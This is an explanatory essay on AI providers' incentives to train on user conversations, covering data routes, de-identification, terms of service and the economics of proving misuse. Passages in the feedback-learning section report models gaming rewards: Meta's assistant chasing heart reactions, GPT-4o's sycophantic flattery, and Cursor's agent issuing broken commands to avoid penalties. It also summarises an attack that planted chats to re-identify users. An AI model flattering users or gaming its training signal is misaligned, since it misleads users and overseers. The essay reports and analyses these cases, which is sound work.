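# AI companies' incentive to train on user conversations, and why it is hard to prove

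## What can happen to a conversation after it is sent

AI companies can improve their models by training them on users' conversations with them. The company that runs a model, called the provider, may hold users' prompts and uploaded files, the model's replies, and signals such as ratings, edits and accepted suggestions. This conversation data can be valuable to the provider and sensitive for the user, because scientists, lawyers and programmers share unpublished results, drafts and code. Many users have agreed to terms that permit training. Outsiders can rarely establish whether a particular conversation helped a particular model, because the provider keeps the relevant records.

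What happened to a user's conversations becomes an urgent question when the provider announces a result close to that user's unpublished work. In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, solved a problem related to a project by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Buckmaster had used the company's coding tool for the project, and he asked whether the model had trained on his sessions or had access to them. In a statement quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), he recalls being told that the model did not look up user data, and getting no answer when he asked again about training. Training on data is a different process from looking it up and leaves different evidence.

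### How a model learns

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them to produce text. Training changes the weights. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the process with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model predicts the next word, at first almost at random, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly so that later predictions improve. Developers repeat this across an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions.

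Further training turns the model into an assistant. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on chosen examples of requests and good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies, a person or a program scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from checking the outcome, such as whether the final answer is correct or the code runs. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) credits this method with making models more reliable in both fields.

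Developers can also use conversations in these later stages. A good exchange can serve as an example to imitate, and a correction shows the developer which reply was wrong. A hard problem with a checkable answer can serve as practice material even if the user never supplied the solution. In a diagram of its training process, OpenAI (2025) lists users "whose data control settings allow model improvements" among the people whose feedback goes into reinforcement learning.

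### Five routes from a conversation to a benefit

A provider can gain from a conversation in at least five ways. For each one, the table shows the trace it would leave and whether a provider denies doing it by saying "we did not access your data", a common reassurance.

| Route | Trace it would leave | Does "we did not access your data" deny it? |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads the conversation | Access logs, ratings, reviewers' notes | Yes, if "we" includes contractors and "your data" includes text without a name on it |
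| A running model looks it up | Search queries and retrieved text in the logs of that run | Yes |
| It enters training | Entries in training datasets; small changes spread across the weights | No |
| A model rewrites or summarises it into new training data | The new text, and a record of its origin if the provider kept one | No |
| Aggregate analysis counts it among many others | Category labels, totals, internal reports | Not necessarily |

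A person may read the conversation. Joseph Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation. A contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of replies. Contractors don't see a username, but they sometimes see a summary of the same user's earlier requests, which in some cases includes where that person may live. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. A reviewer could therefore read a specialist's draft, although the reviewer's job is to judge the replies, not to collect ideas. The ratings are used to improve the model, so human review and training often go together.

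In look-up, a running model uses a search tool to fetch stored text and works with it while composing a reply, without any change to the model's weights. Memory features do something like this openly within one user's account. A researcher would worry about look-up across accounts, where a provider's own agents read another user's drafts. A provider that logs what its agents retrieve can check for this and say definitively whether it happened. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes agents that could read a cached version of the internet and run code, and states that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". As for training, OpenAI thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models. The company later said that an investigation had ruled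 out any influence from their recent sessions, according to Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), a summary of Tom Howarth's report in *Science*.

A company can train a model on a conversation without anyone searching for it or reading it. Software can collect conversations from accounts whose settings allow it, filter them and mix them with other material. An engineer running that process could truthfully say that nobody had looked at a given user's work, even though the model had learned from it. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless the user opts out. Dates can sometimes rule out training, because a conversation cannot have affected weights that the provider fixed before the user sent it.

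Providers have published little about how much a model learns from one conversation. Willison asks what "used to improve model performance" means, and raises three questions. Could another user later extract an API key, a kind of password for software, that slipped into a coding session? Could a competitor learn in six months' time about a company's future plans that someone discussed? Could someone's partial solution to a famous mathematical problem help a later model solve it first for somebody else? To leak the key, the model would have to reproduce an exact string. A person at OpenAI assured Willison that the company takes great pains to prevent such "regurgitation", but did not describe how. The mathematical case requires no copying. The model might only have become a little more likely to try a certain method, and a filter against repeated text would not catch that.

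The closest to an official account is OpenAI's guidance for business customers who choose to share their data, which lists identifying usage patterns, measuring model quality and informing "future evaluation and training of models". Improvement in this sense includes work that doesn't directly change a model's weights. For instance, engineers could turn requests that the model handled badly into a test, then look for ways to raise the score without training on those requests.

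Models also generate training material, known as synthetic data. OpenAI's 2025 diagram describes increasing use of its own models to produce this data for future ones, partly for privacy reasons. A user's conversation could enter training this way if a model turned the transcript into a problem with a worked solution. It could also enter less directly, if a model already trained on transcripts generated new text that reflected what it had learned. OpenAI's descriptions of synthetic data do not identify user conversations as a source, so this is possible but not documented. Because the new text may share no sentences with the original conversation, a promise not to train on transcripts covers it only if the promise extends to material derived from them.

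### What providers learn from conversations in bulk

Aggregate analysis means studying many conversations together to learn what users do, without training a model on them. Anthropic built a system for this called Clio. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A model first summarises each conversation, under instructions to omit private information. Software then groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a last check removes descriptions that still contain private details. An example run over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. The tool is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic lent it to three outside research groups in 2026 and afterwards described the process. An analyst writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation in the study,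 and the analyst sees only categories and percentages.

Providers have used methods of this kind to study scientists in particular. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics using ChatGPT. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) drew on 207,000 research sessions. Google's *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) used about 15 million anonymised interactions with the Gemini models, and remarks that leading AI companies "hold real-time telemetry on how researchers actually use models".

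Many of the uses these studies report are broad, such as reading, writing, coding and data analysis, but some are closer to the research itself. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that in the OpenAI study, scientists asked ChatGPT to refine an idea they already had in about 36% of the messages concerned with forming ideas, and to propose a research question in about 23%. An analyst could use the same technique to ask more specific questions, such as which open problem each mathematician is attempting and where the attempts stall. According to Research POP's summary of the report in *Science*, Howarth raises this concern as a potential route of exposure, not as evidence about how any disputed result arose.

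A company can accurately deny accessing conversations even while it analyses them this way. OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* states that the company "did not review any user or customer content", and also that automated classifiers analysed usage of ChatGPT and ChatGPT Enterprise. Both statements can be true if "review" means reading by a person. A company can also analyse conversations it does not train on. According to 智东西, OpenAI does not train on data from the academics' plan by default. The company still classified those academics' messages by research activity, though its research team saw only the classifiers' results, not the messages.

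### Why removing a name does not remove an idea

De-identified data is data from which the provider has removed names and account links. OpenAI's diagram shows this step before ChatGPT conversations are used to improve models, and describes a filter that masks personal information such as names, phone numbers and emails "while preserving valuable context". Masking those details removes much of the danger for a patient or a customer, but a researcher may be more concerned about the content that remains.

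Suppose a chemist types a name and a university, then writes that a catalyst stops degrading if the salt is added before heating. A perfect filter for personal information would delete the name and the university. It would keep the finding about the salt, which is the part a competitor would want, because that isn't personal information.

In a small field, leaving out the author's name may not protect them. If only a dozen people in the world work on a problem, an unusual lemma or an unpublished measurement can point to one of them. According to Howarth's report, a few people who repeatedly discuss an unusual problem also stand out from ordinary patterns of use, and protections designed for large populations may not suit such groups.

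Clio offers some protection by removing clusters with too few accounts before any analyst sees them, so Tamkin and colleagues describe it as poor at finding rare behaviour. But the provider sets the minimum size and can remove it. When Anthropic runs Clio for safety enforcement, it does not apply the size limits, and a small number of authorised staff can link results back to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that totals could reveal something sensitive about a community without exposing any one member.

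The protections can also fail when an attacker plants chats. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) did this to a local copy of Clio containing invented medical chats, and recovered the medical history of up to 65% of the targets. They conclude that layers of filtering are not enough without a formal mathematical guarantee of privacy. Anthropic commissioned an outside audit of the data it shared with researchers, and the auditors could not re-identify any user. Both tests concern outsiders who see only the summaries, but the provider holds the conversations themselves. For a researcher worried about the provider, internal access rules therefore matter more than the quality of the summaries.

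### Why deleting a chat does not undo training

Deleting a chat removes it from the user's history, but copies may remain in the provider's storage for a time. OpenAI may keep even a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Litigation can extend these periods. When The New York Times and other plaintiffs asked a court to make OpenAI retain all user content indefinitely, the company told users that the demand affected consumer and ordinary API accounts, but not Enterprise and Edu customers.

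None of this affects a model that has already trained on the chat. OpenAI says its models keep no copies of their training data and only adjust their weights. But the company also removes duplicates and trains its models not to repeat the data, which would be unnecessary if they couldn't repeat it. Still, the weights contain no separate entry for one conversation that an engineer could find and erase, because many other texts have shaped the same numbers.

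A provider can be certain of removing a conversation's influence only by retraining the model from a point before the conversation was used. Attempts to remove such influence are called machine unlearning, and they include methods that approximate retraining with less computation. A user has no simple way to confirm that an attempt has worked. OpenAI applies a user's choice to opt out of training to new conversations, so opting out does not remove what a model has already learned from old ones.

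### What the type of account changes

Consumer accounts, including many paid ones, commonly let the provider train on conversations unless the user opts out. With business accounts, the provider usually does not train on the content unless the organisation agrees. The same generally holds for API accounts, through which a customer's own software sends requests to the model. Content that is not used for training may still be stored. For example, OpenAI may keep logs of API use to detect abuse, and those logs can contain prompts and replies.

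Zero data retention goes further. Under this contract term, the provider does not store conversations after answering, so there is nothing for a person to read later, a model to look up or a training run to collect. Software could in principle still classify a request while answering it and keep only the label, so a customer concerned about aggregate analysis would need the contract to address it.

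Studies, as well as companies, differ in whether they analyze business use. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published usage statistics. OpenAI's workplace report covered ChatGPT Enterprise, and Google's sample included traffic from the Gemini API.

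## Why a provider gains from professionals' conversations

A provider can gain from professionals' conversations in two ways. Conversations from many people can make a model better generally, though no single user matters much to that improvement. One conversation can also contain a hint, such as which approach to an open problem has started to work, that could save a competitor a long search. Several experiments have measured the general improvement. The value of a hint depends on the problem, and is easiest to see with invented numbers.

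### What a working session records

Public text mostly shows finished work. A published proof leaves out the approaches that failed, and a finished program does not show what the programmer tried and deleted.

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, got better results from recordings of programmers at work than from their finished changes when it trained a model to predict a programmer's next edit. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* describes a first attempt that used pull requests, the sets of changes that programmers submit for review. The resulting model tended not to edit unfinished code, often suggested nothing, and performed worse than an ordinary language model. Pull requests show only the final state of a change. They leave out the order of the edits, the abandoned edits, and the moments when the right action was to leave the code alone.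 GitHub then recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company, and training on these produced the first model to beat the ordinary ones. A small amount of carefully chosen data worked better than a larger amount chosen less carefully.

Sessions with coding agents, which write and run code on request, are full of corrections. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had chosen to publish their logs. In about half of all turns, users corrected the agent, rejected its work, reported a failure or interrupted it. Only 59% of the agents' code remained in the version users saved to the project, and users deleted most of the rest. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps to one goal and meticulously corrects the agent. These were early adopters working on public projects, so other programmers may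 behave differently.

Ordinary chat is less informative than professionals' conversations. Much of the research uses WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations whose users received free access in exchange for sharing their logs. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that in about 27% of WildChat messages, users tried a request again and gave some feedback on the last reply. The share was 83% after the fifth turn, so long conversations, the kind someone has while working through a hard problem, contain the most feedback. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) counted only explicit opinions and found that 17% of follow-up messages were negative, 1% were positive and 82% expressed no view.

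A specialist's conversation may also contain a hard, unpublished problem, or a report that a promising method fails at a particular step. That report is useful to anyone else attempting the problem because they can avoid spending time on the same approach. OpenAI's study of academics' messages found that specialists do discuss unfinished ideas with these models.

### What training on users' data has achieved

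OpenAI was training on customers' requests before ChatGPT existed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used customers' prompts to train InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions. The customers had typed these prompts into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, where a recurring notice said that their data could be used for training. The researchers took no more than 200 prompts from any one user, filtered out personal information, and did not use data from customers who had built the model into their own products. Forty contractors wrote example answers to some prompts and ranked the model's answers to others.

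People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT also beat a baseline model 73% of the time, while two models trained on public collections of language tasks beat it 27% and 30% of the time. Customers' requests were evidently different from the tasks researchers had collected. But the comparison does not show how much the customers' prompts helped, because InstructGPT also learned from the contractors' rankings and the other two models did not.

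Later researchers dropped the contractors and tried to learn from users' own reactions. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from a reply the model has already given and the user's next message. They then ask how likely the same model would have been to write each token of that reply, a token being a word or part of one, if it had seen the user's next message in advance. The training signal for each token is

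log [ P(token | conversation, next message) / P(token | conversation) ]

Training makes a token more likely when this number is positive and less likely when it is negative. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The model gives the extra words a lower probability when its input includes the complaint, so training discourages them without anyone having to label anything or write a better answer.

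The researchers applied this to 14,000 WildChat conversations and four small models, and most gains were modest. A model with 8 billion weights rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of how often a judge prefers its answers, and from 14.0% to 15.5% on hard mathematics and programming prompts. A model half that size gained more on the first test, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but dropped from 9.0% to 7.8% on the second.

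Peng and colleagues used 186,000 pieces of feedback from WildChat to train a reward model, a program that scores replies. They then used its scores to train a different model on prompts from another source. That model's average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used a conventional reward model. The improved model never trained on the WildChat conversations themselves, so a provider's promise not to train on transcripts would have to cover reward models to rule out this use.

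Training on user feedback does not always improve a model. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had a stronger model rewrite replies in light of users' complaints, then trained weaker models on the results. This worked well on short questions. On longer and harder ones, the weaker models usually did better after training on the stronger model's fresh answers to randomly chosen prompts. One model scored 31.8 with the complaints and 56.2 without them. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess at unspoken wishes may make a model worse at following clear instructions.

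Selection may explain some of the disagreement. Jin and colleagues gained 2.5 points on their test of how well a model served individual users when they trained on rewritten replies without filtering them for quality, and 23.4 points when they filtered them. They also found that data from 1,268 users worked better than the same amount of data from ten, and Peng and colleagues also got better results with more users. For general improvement, a provider therefore wants conversations from many users but doesn't need those of any particular person.

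These experiments used small models and members of the public, so they provide little direct evidence about specialists. Jin and colleagues also wanted to study difficult reasoning but found no open collection of real conversations about it, so they simulated users who told the model which step of a mathematical solution looked wrong, without giving the right answer. Training on 10,000 flawed solutions with such comments raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. If real experts' comments work as well, a provider with many mathematicians among its users has a supply of useful training data that academic researchers lack.

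### What coding companies have gained

Coding tools provide the best evidence from commercial products, because users quickly accept or reject each suggestion. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model proposes the programmer's next change. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that the model handles over 400 million requests a day and describe training it on what users accept and reject.

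They give a simplified version of the scoring. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is *a*, the average score for making a suggestion is

0.75*a* − 0.25(1 − *a*) = *a* − 0.25

so the model does best by speaking up only when it expects acceptance at least a quarter of the time. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Taken together, those figures imply that the total number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Users got about as much help with fewer interruptions.

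Cursor later extended the method to Composer, its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' responses into scores, adjusts the weights, tests the result and releases it. A cycle takes about five hours. In a trial comparing versions on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These improvements are small, but they may add up to a large one over a year if a company can run several cycles a day.

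GitHub reports larger figures. Users accepted suggestions from three successive releases of its edit model at rates 10%, 23% and 27% higher than those of the version each replaced. But every release combined several changes, so the figures do not show how much of the improvement came from users' data. GitHub also says in *Updates to GitHub Copilot interaction data usage policy* that training on Microsoft employees' interactions brought "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several languages, but it gives no numbers. It cited those improvements when it announced that from April 24, 2026, it would train on data from individual subscribers who did not opt out. GitHub thought the data valuable enough to justify the change, even though some customers were bound to dislike it.

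The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright suggest why small improvements could matter so much to a company. Their paper *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023) models firms that improve their products by learning from customers. Learning across users improves the product for everybody, so a firm with more customers can improve faster and attract still more. Learning from one user's history improves the product for that person, who then has a reason not to switch. In both cases, a customer is worth more to the firm than the price they pay. The size of the advantage depends on how quickly extra data stops helping. A rival can catch up if most of the benefit comes from, say, the first million conversations.

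### When learning from users makes a model worse

People don't always reward good answers. Meta trained versions of its assistant to earn more "Love" reactions, hearts that users can attach to a reply, and tested each on at least a million prompts from live users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts, though only about one reply in a thousand had received one before. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also started saying goodbye without being asked, because people give hearts at the end of pleasant conversations. A milder version received 9.7% more hearts and scored 4% lower on helpfulness.

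OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Tests on a small number of users had not caught the problem, because those users liked the new model.

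Acceptance rates can also mislead. GitHub first tuned its code completions for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short and simple suggestions. It now also measures how much of the accepted text stays in the code, according to its post *The road to better completions*. Cursor had a different problem with Composer. The training process originally discarded any example with an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid the penalty by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail.

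Such failures make professionals' conversations more attractive as training data. A heart reaction shows that someone was pleased, but a chemist who writes that a yield is impossible, or a programmer who pastes in an error message, gives the provider something it can check. So the incentive to train is strongest for detailed corrections, which are also the messages most likely to contain unpublished work.

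### What one hint could save

A hint is valuable because research largely consists of trying approaches, most of which fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has ten possible approaches to a problem. Exactly one will work, all are equally likely to be the right one, and each costs $1.5 million to try. If the provider tries them one after another, it will need 5.5 attempts on average and spend $8.25 million. If a user's conversation reveals the right one, the provider pays for a single attempt and saves $6.75 million on average.

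Weaker hints are worth less, as the same invented example shows.

| What the provider learns | Average cost of the search | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $8.25m | None |
| Which approach works | $1.50m | $6.75m |
| That five particular approaches fail | $4.50m | $3.75m |
| A tip that is right half the time | $5.25m | $3.00m |
| A slight lean: one approach rises from 10% to 12% likely | $8.10m | $0.15m |

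Ordinary training on one conversation might make a model slightly more inclined to try a certain method, and the last row is closest to that case. A person who read the conversation, or an agent that looked it up, could get the full hint, which in this example is worth 45 times as much as the slight inclination. A researcher worried about losing a discovery therefore has more to fear, per conversation, from a person reading it or an agent looking it up than from training, although training may reach many more conversations.

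Search costs of this size are realistic for a famous problem. OpenAI executives put the cost of its Navier–Stokes solution in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. That effort began with a rumour that others had succeeded. Such a rumour hints that a problem is ready to be solved, even without revealing how. Willison compares this to computer security, where news that a flaw exists can be enough for someone to set agents looking for it.

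The owner of a hint would normally have trouble selling it, for a reason Kenneth Arrow described in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay. Inventors get around this with patents and confidentiality agreements, but a mathematician can't patent the idea of trying a certain estimate. A user of an AI model discloses the idea before any bargaining, because they have to explain it to get help with it, and they pay the provider for the service. After that, only the provider's terms, the law and the provider's own restraint limit what else it does with the idea.

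### When using a hint would pay

Consider a provider that cares only about money and could exploit a hint against its own promises. Let *V* be the gain, *p* the probability that someone catches the provider and proves it, and *L* the loss if that happens. Using the hint pays if

*V* > *p* × *L*

If proof of misuse would cost the provider $1 billion in lost customers, damages and legal fees, the $6.75 million gain from the example makes the hint financially worth using when the chance of proof is below 6.75 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.7%. If the loss were $10 billion, that threshold would fall to about 0.07%. A larger gain would raise it. If being first to a famous result were worth $50 million in publicity, the threshold would be 5% at a loss of $1 billion.

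The difficulty of proof matters because heavier penalties, which raise *L*, do little to deter misuse if *p* is close to zero. *p* is the chance that someone both suspects misuse and proves it. If outsiders would suspect one case in ten and could prove one suspected case in twenty, *p* is 0.5%, and even a billion-dollar loss would not quite deter the provider in the example.

When users have agreed to training, the provider has no breach to hide and risks little beyond annoying some customers. Even a provider acting in good faith therefore has a strong incentive to train on those conversations.

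The inequality shows where a provider would be most tempted to break a promise, which is where a single conversation is very valuable and misuse would be very hard to prove. It is not evidence of what any provider has done, because honest and dishonest companies face the same temptation. It also leaves out conscience, professional norms and the possibility that people within a company disagree.

### What holds a provider back

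Customers can leave without waiting for proof of misuse. Washington State University restricted the use of personal Copilot plans with its code after GitHub openly announced that it would train on those plans' interaction data by default, though nobody had accused GitHub of misusing data. WSU's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* says staff must use university-managed business or enterprise licences unless they have turned training off and got prior written approval. GitHub had already exempted business and enterprise plans from the change, which suggests that it did not think those customers' data was worth the risk of losing their business.

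Suspicion only discourages misuse, however, if misuse makes suspicion more likely. Suppose a public accusation costs the provider $200 million, and the chance of one is 5% if the provider ignores the hint and 8% if it uses it. The extra three percentage points cost $6 million on average, which almost cancels the $6.75 million gain. But if outsiders would be equally suspicious either way, because they can see only that the provider solved the problem, using the hint adds nothing to the expected cost of an accusation, which the provider bears even if it is innocent.

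Employees may also talk. If twenty people know about a deliberate misuse, and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it with evidence, the chance that at least one does so is about 18%, far above the 0.7% threshold. Leaks are a real prospect in this industry, since leaked documents revealed how OpenAI's contractors read conversations. But the risk of leaks protects users mainly against deliberate reading and look-up, which somebody has to order or carry out. An automated training process may include a particular person's work without any employee knowing.

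A provider may not need users' conversations, because it can pay experts to write problems and corrections, record its own staff, or generate the data. GitHub recorded volunteers inside the company, had a large model grade suggestions on unlabelled code, and trained a smaller model on the output of larger ones. Simulated users are also improving. *SWE-Together* (2026) tests coding agents with a simulated user, and human annotators could not reliably tell its sessions from real ones.

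The substitutes have gaps, though. The simulated user in *SWE-Together* cannot interrupt the agent or edit files, and works best on tasks with clear goals and measurable outcomes. *SWE-Together* also builds its tasks from real sessions, so the simulation still depends on real data. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor found it much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer, and gave that as a reason to train on live users. Synthetic data is thus most likely to replace conversations where software can check the answer. It is a poorer replacement for an expert's judgement about which half-finished idea deserves another month of work, and it cannot replace a user's hint, because a provider needs the hint only when it cannot generate it itself.

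### Why an honest provider loses too

Customers who can't tell a careful provider from a careless one will not pay extra for care. George Akerlof described this problem in the used-car market in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls, and the price falls again.

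This could happen with confidentiality, as an example with invented prices shows. A laboratory would pay $100 a month per researcher for a model that is certain to keep its ideas private, and $40 for one that might not. It thinks the two kinds of provider are equally common, so it offers $70. Suppose a confidential service costs the provider $75, including strict access controls and the training data it gives up, while a careless service costs $35. At $70, the careful provider loses $5 per researcher each month and the careless one makes $35. If careful providers leave the market or stop being careful, laboratories will come to expect careless service and offer only $40. Both sides would have preferred the $100 service, which the careful provider could have sold at a profit.

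Reputation normally limits this kind of failure, because a driver who buys a bad car eventually finds out and tells others. But a laboratory may never find out how a provider used its conversations, so a provider that has misused them undetected for years can have the same reputation as one that never has.

The obvious remedy is for careful providers to disclose their practices. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained when this works. Suppose that sellers can stay silent but cannot lie. The best seller discloses its quality so that buyers don't assume it is average. Buyers then think less of the sellers who remain silent, so the next best discloses too, and so on until buyers can identify the worst seller by its silence. Even companies with something to hide therefore come under pressure to disclose it.

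The argument depends on buyers being able to check what sellers disclose. If they cannot, a careless provider can make the same privacy promise as a careful one, and the promise does not help customers tell them apart. An offer to pay damages for breaking the promise would be more convincing, because it would cost a dishonest provider more than an honest one. But customers could collect damages only if they could prove that the provider broke its promise.

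## What policies, leaks and investigations show

Providers' published terms are the easiest evidence to find, but they establish only what a provider is allowed to do with conversations, which can differ from what it does. Since 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms have allowed it to train on chats unless the user opts out. But in 2026, after a biologist said that his group had shared unpublished drafts with Claude, the company responded that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, according to Research POP. The response is consistent with the terms, because a company doesn't have to use a permission it has. Leaked documents and official investigations provide more direct evidence of actual practice, but they describe it in general and don't show whether a particular user's text was used in training.

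### What the terms allow

The May 18 version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lets the company train on what consumers give it unless they opt out. This includes prompts, uploaded files, images, audio, video and data from connected services. A researcher who links a cloud drive to ChatGPT may therefore share more than they type. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats. The policy does not cover content from business customers, including API customers, whose contracts set the terms instead.

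OpenAI has since revised the policy. OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026), dated September 2, kept the exclusion for business content. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lists a US version that took effect on September 10 and still allows training unless the user opts out. To know what they had agreed to on a given day, a researcher has to find the version that applied then and remember their account settings at the time.

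Other large providers have similar defaults. In the table, OpenAI's terms come from the May 2026 policy and its help pages. The other companies published theirs in 2025 and may have changed them since.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini app) | Microsoft (Copilot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consumer accounts** | Trains unless the user opts out | Trains unless the user opts out | Trains unless the user opts out | Trains unless the user opts out, in most countries |
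| **Business accounts** | No training by default | No training by default | No training by default | No training by default |
| **What the provider may still use or keep after an opt-out** | Conversations the user rates; content needed for safety or legal reasons | Conversations the user rates; conversations flagged for safety | Feedback the user sends; all chats for up to 72 hours | Conversations needed for safety and security |
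| **Retention of consumer chats** | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to five years if the user allows training; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion | 18 months by default; up to three years if a reviewer has seen them | 18 months by default |
| **De-identified data** | May use it for research and improvement, and share it | May use it for research and training | Keeps reviewed chats separately from the account, even if the user deletes the originals | Removes names and contact details before training |

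At both OpenAI and Anthropic, a user who rates a reply lets the company train on the whole conversation, not just the rated reply, even if they have otherwise opted out. Providers want detailed criticism more than any other feedback, so this exception covers some of the most valuable conversations.

OpenAI's policy covers de-identified data separately from training. The company may use this data to analyse how people use its products, to improve them and to conduct research, and may share it with third parties. The policy explains how to opt out of training, but the paragraph on de-identified data mentions no opt-out. OpenAI promises not to re-identify anyone unless the law requires it.

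De-identification also limits what a user can delete. OpenAI removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for safety and legal reasons. If the user had allowed training, the company can also keep text that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. So a chemist who allows training in March and deletes everything in June may leave behind a copy of their work without their name on it. That copy could go into a later training run, which is a separate problem from the difficulty of removing what a trained model has already learned.

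### Anthropic's change of terms

Before August 2025, Anthropic generally did not train on consumer chats, except those that users sent as feedback or otherwise volunteered and those that its safety systems flagged. It then announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that users of the free, Pro and Max plans would choose whether to allow training on their chats and coding sessions. Existing users saw a pop-up in which Anthropic had already switched permission on. To keep using Claude, they had to make a choice by the final deadline of October 8. The change did not apply to business, government, education or API customers.

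People often keep default settings, so some users probably gave permission without deciding to. The new terms also covered old chats if a user resumed them, so asking one more question in a conversation from the spring could bring the whole conversation into training.

Anthropic extended retention from 30 days to five years for users who allowed training. It explained that models released in 2025 had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier, and that consistent data over that period helps. On that schedule, a conversation from late 2026 could contribute to a model released in 2028. So even if a researcher finds no sign of their work in today's models, a later model could still learn from it. Turning off the training setting keeps stored chats out of future training runs, but not out of runs that have already started.

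### What the Stanford study found

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) compares the policies of six US companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It takes most of its categories from California's consumer privacy law and applies them to each company's main policy and to the linked sub-policies and help pages that a user would have to read for complete information.

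All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some appeared to keep the chats indefinitely. The training material could include uploaded files and sensitive information, such as health details. Four of the six appeared to include children's chats. King and colleagues also found that the policies often left out essential information about what the companies did.

The repeated "appeared" shows that even specialists who compared the documents line by line could not say for certain what the companies did. Someone deciding whether to paste in a draft has much less time to read them. The study examined only the documents, so it also could not test whether the companies followed their own policies. It is still good evidence that in 2025 the industry normally trained on consumers' conversations by default, and that anyone who wanted something else had to act.

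### What a provider can study without training

OpenAI's study of academics' messages shows how much a provider can learn from conversations that it does not train on by default. In July 2026, the company began offering the free accounts covered by the study. It promised "business-grade privacy and security protections" in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Applicants had to verify where they worked and give information about their active research.

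The study by Liao and colleagues covered 580,186 scientific messages from August 20 to September 22, or about 319 per participant, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). The messages came from ChatGPT and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 智东西 reports.

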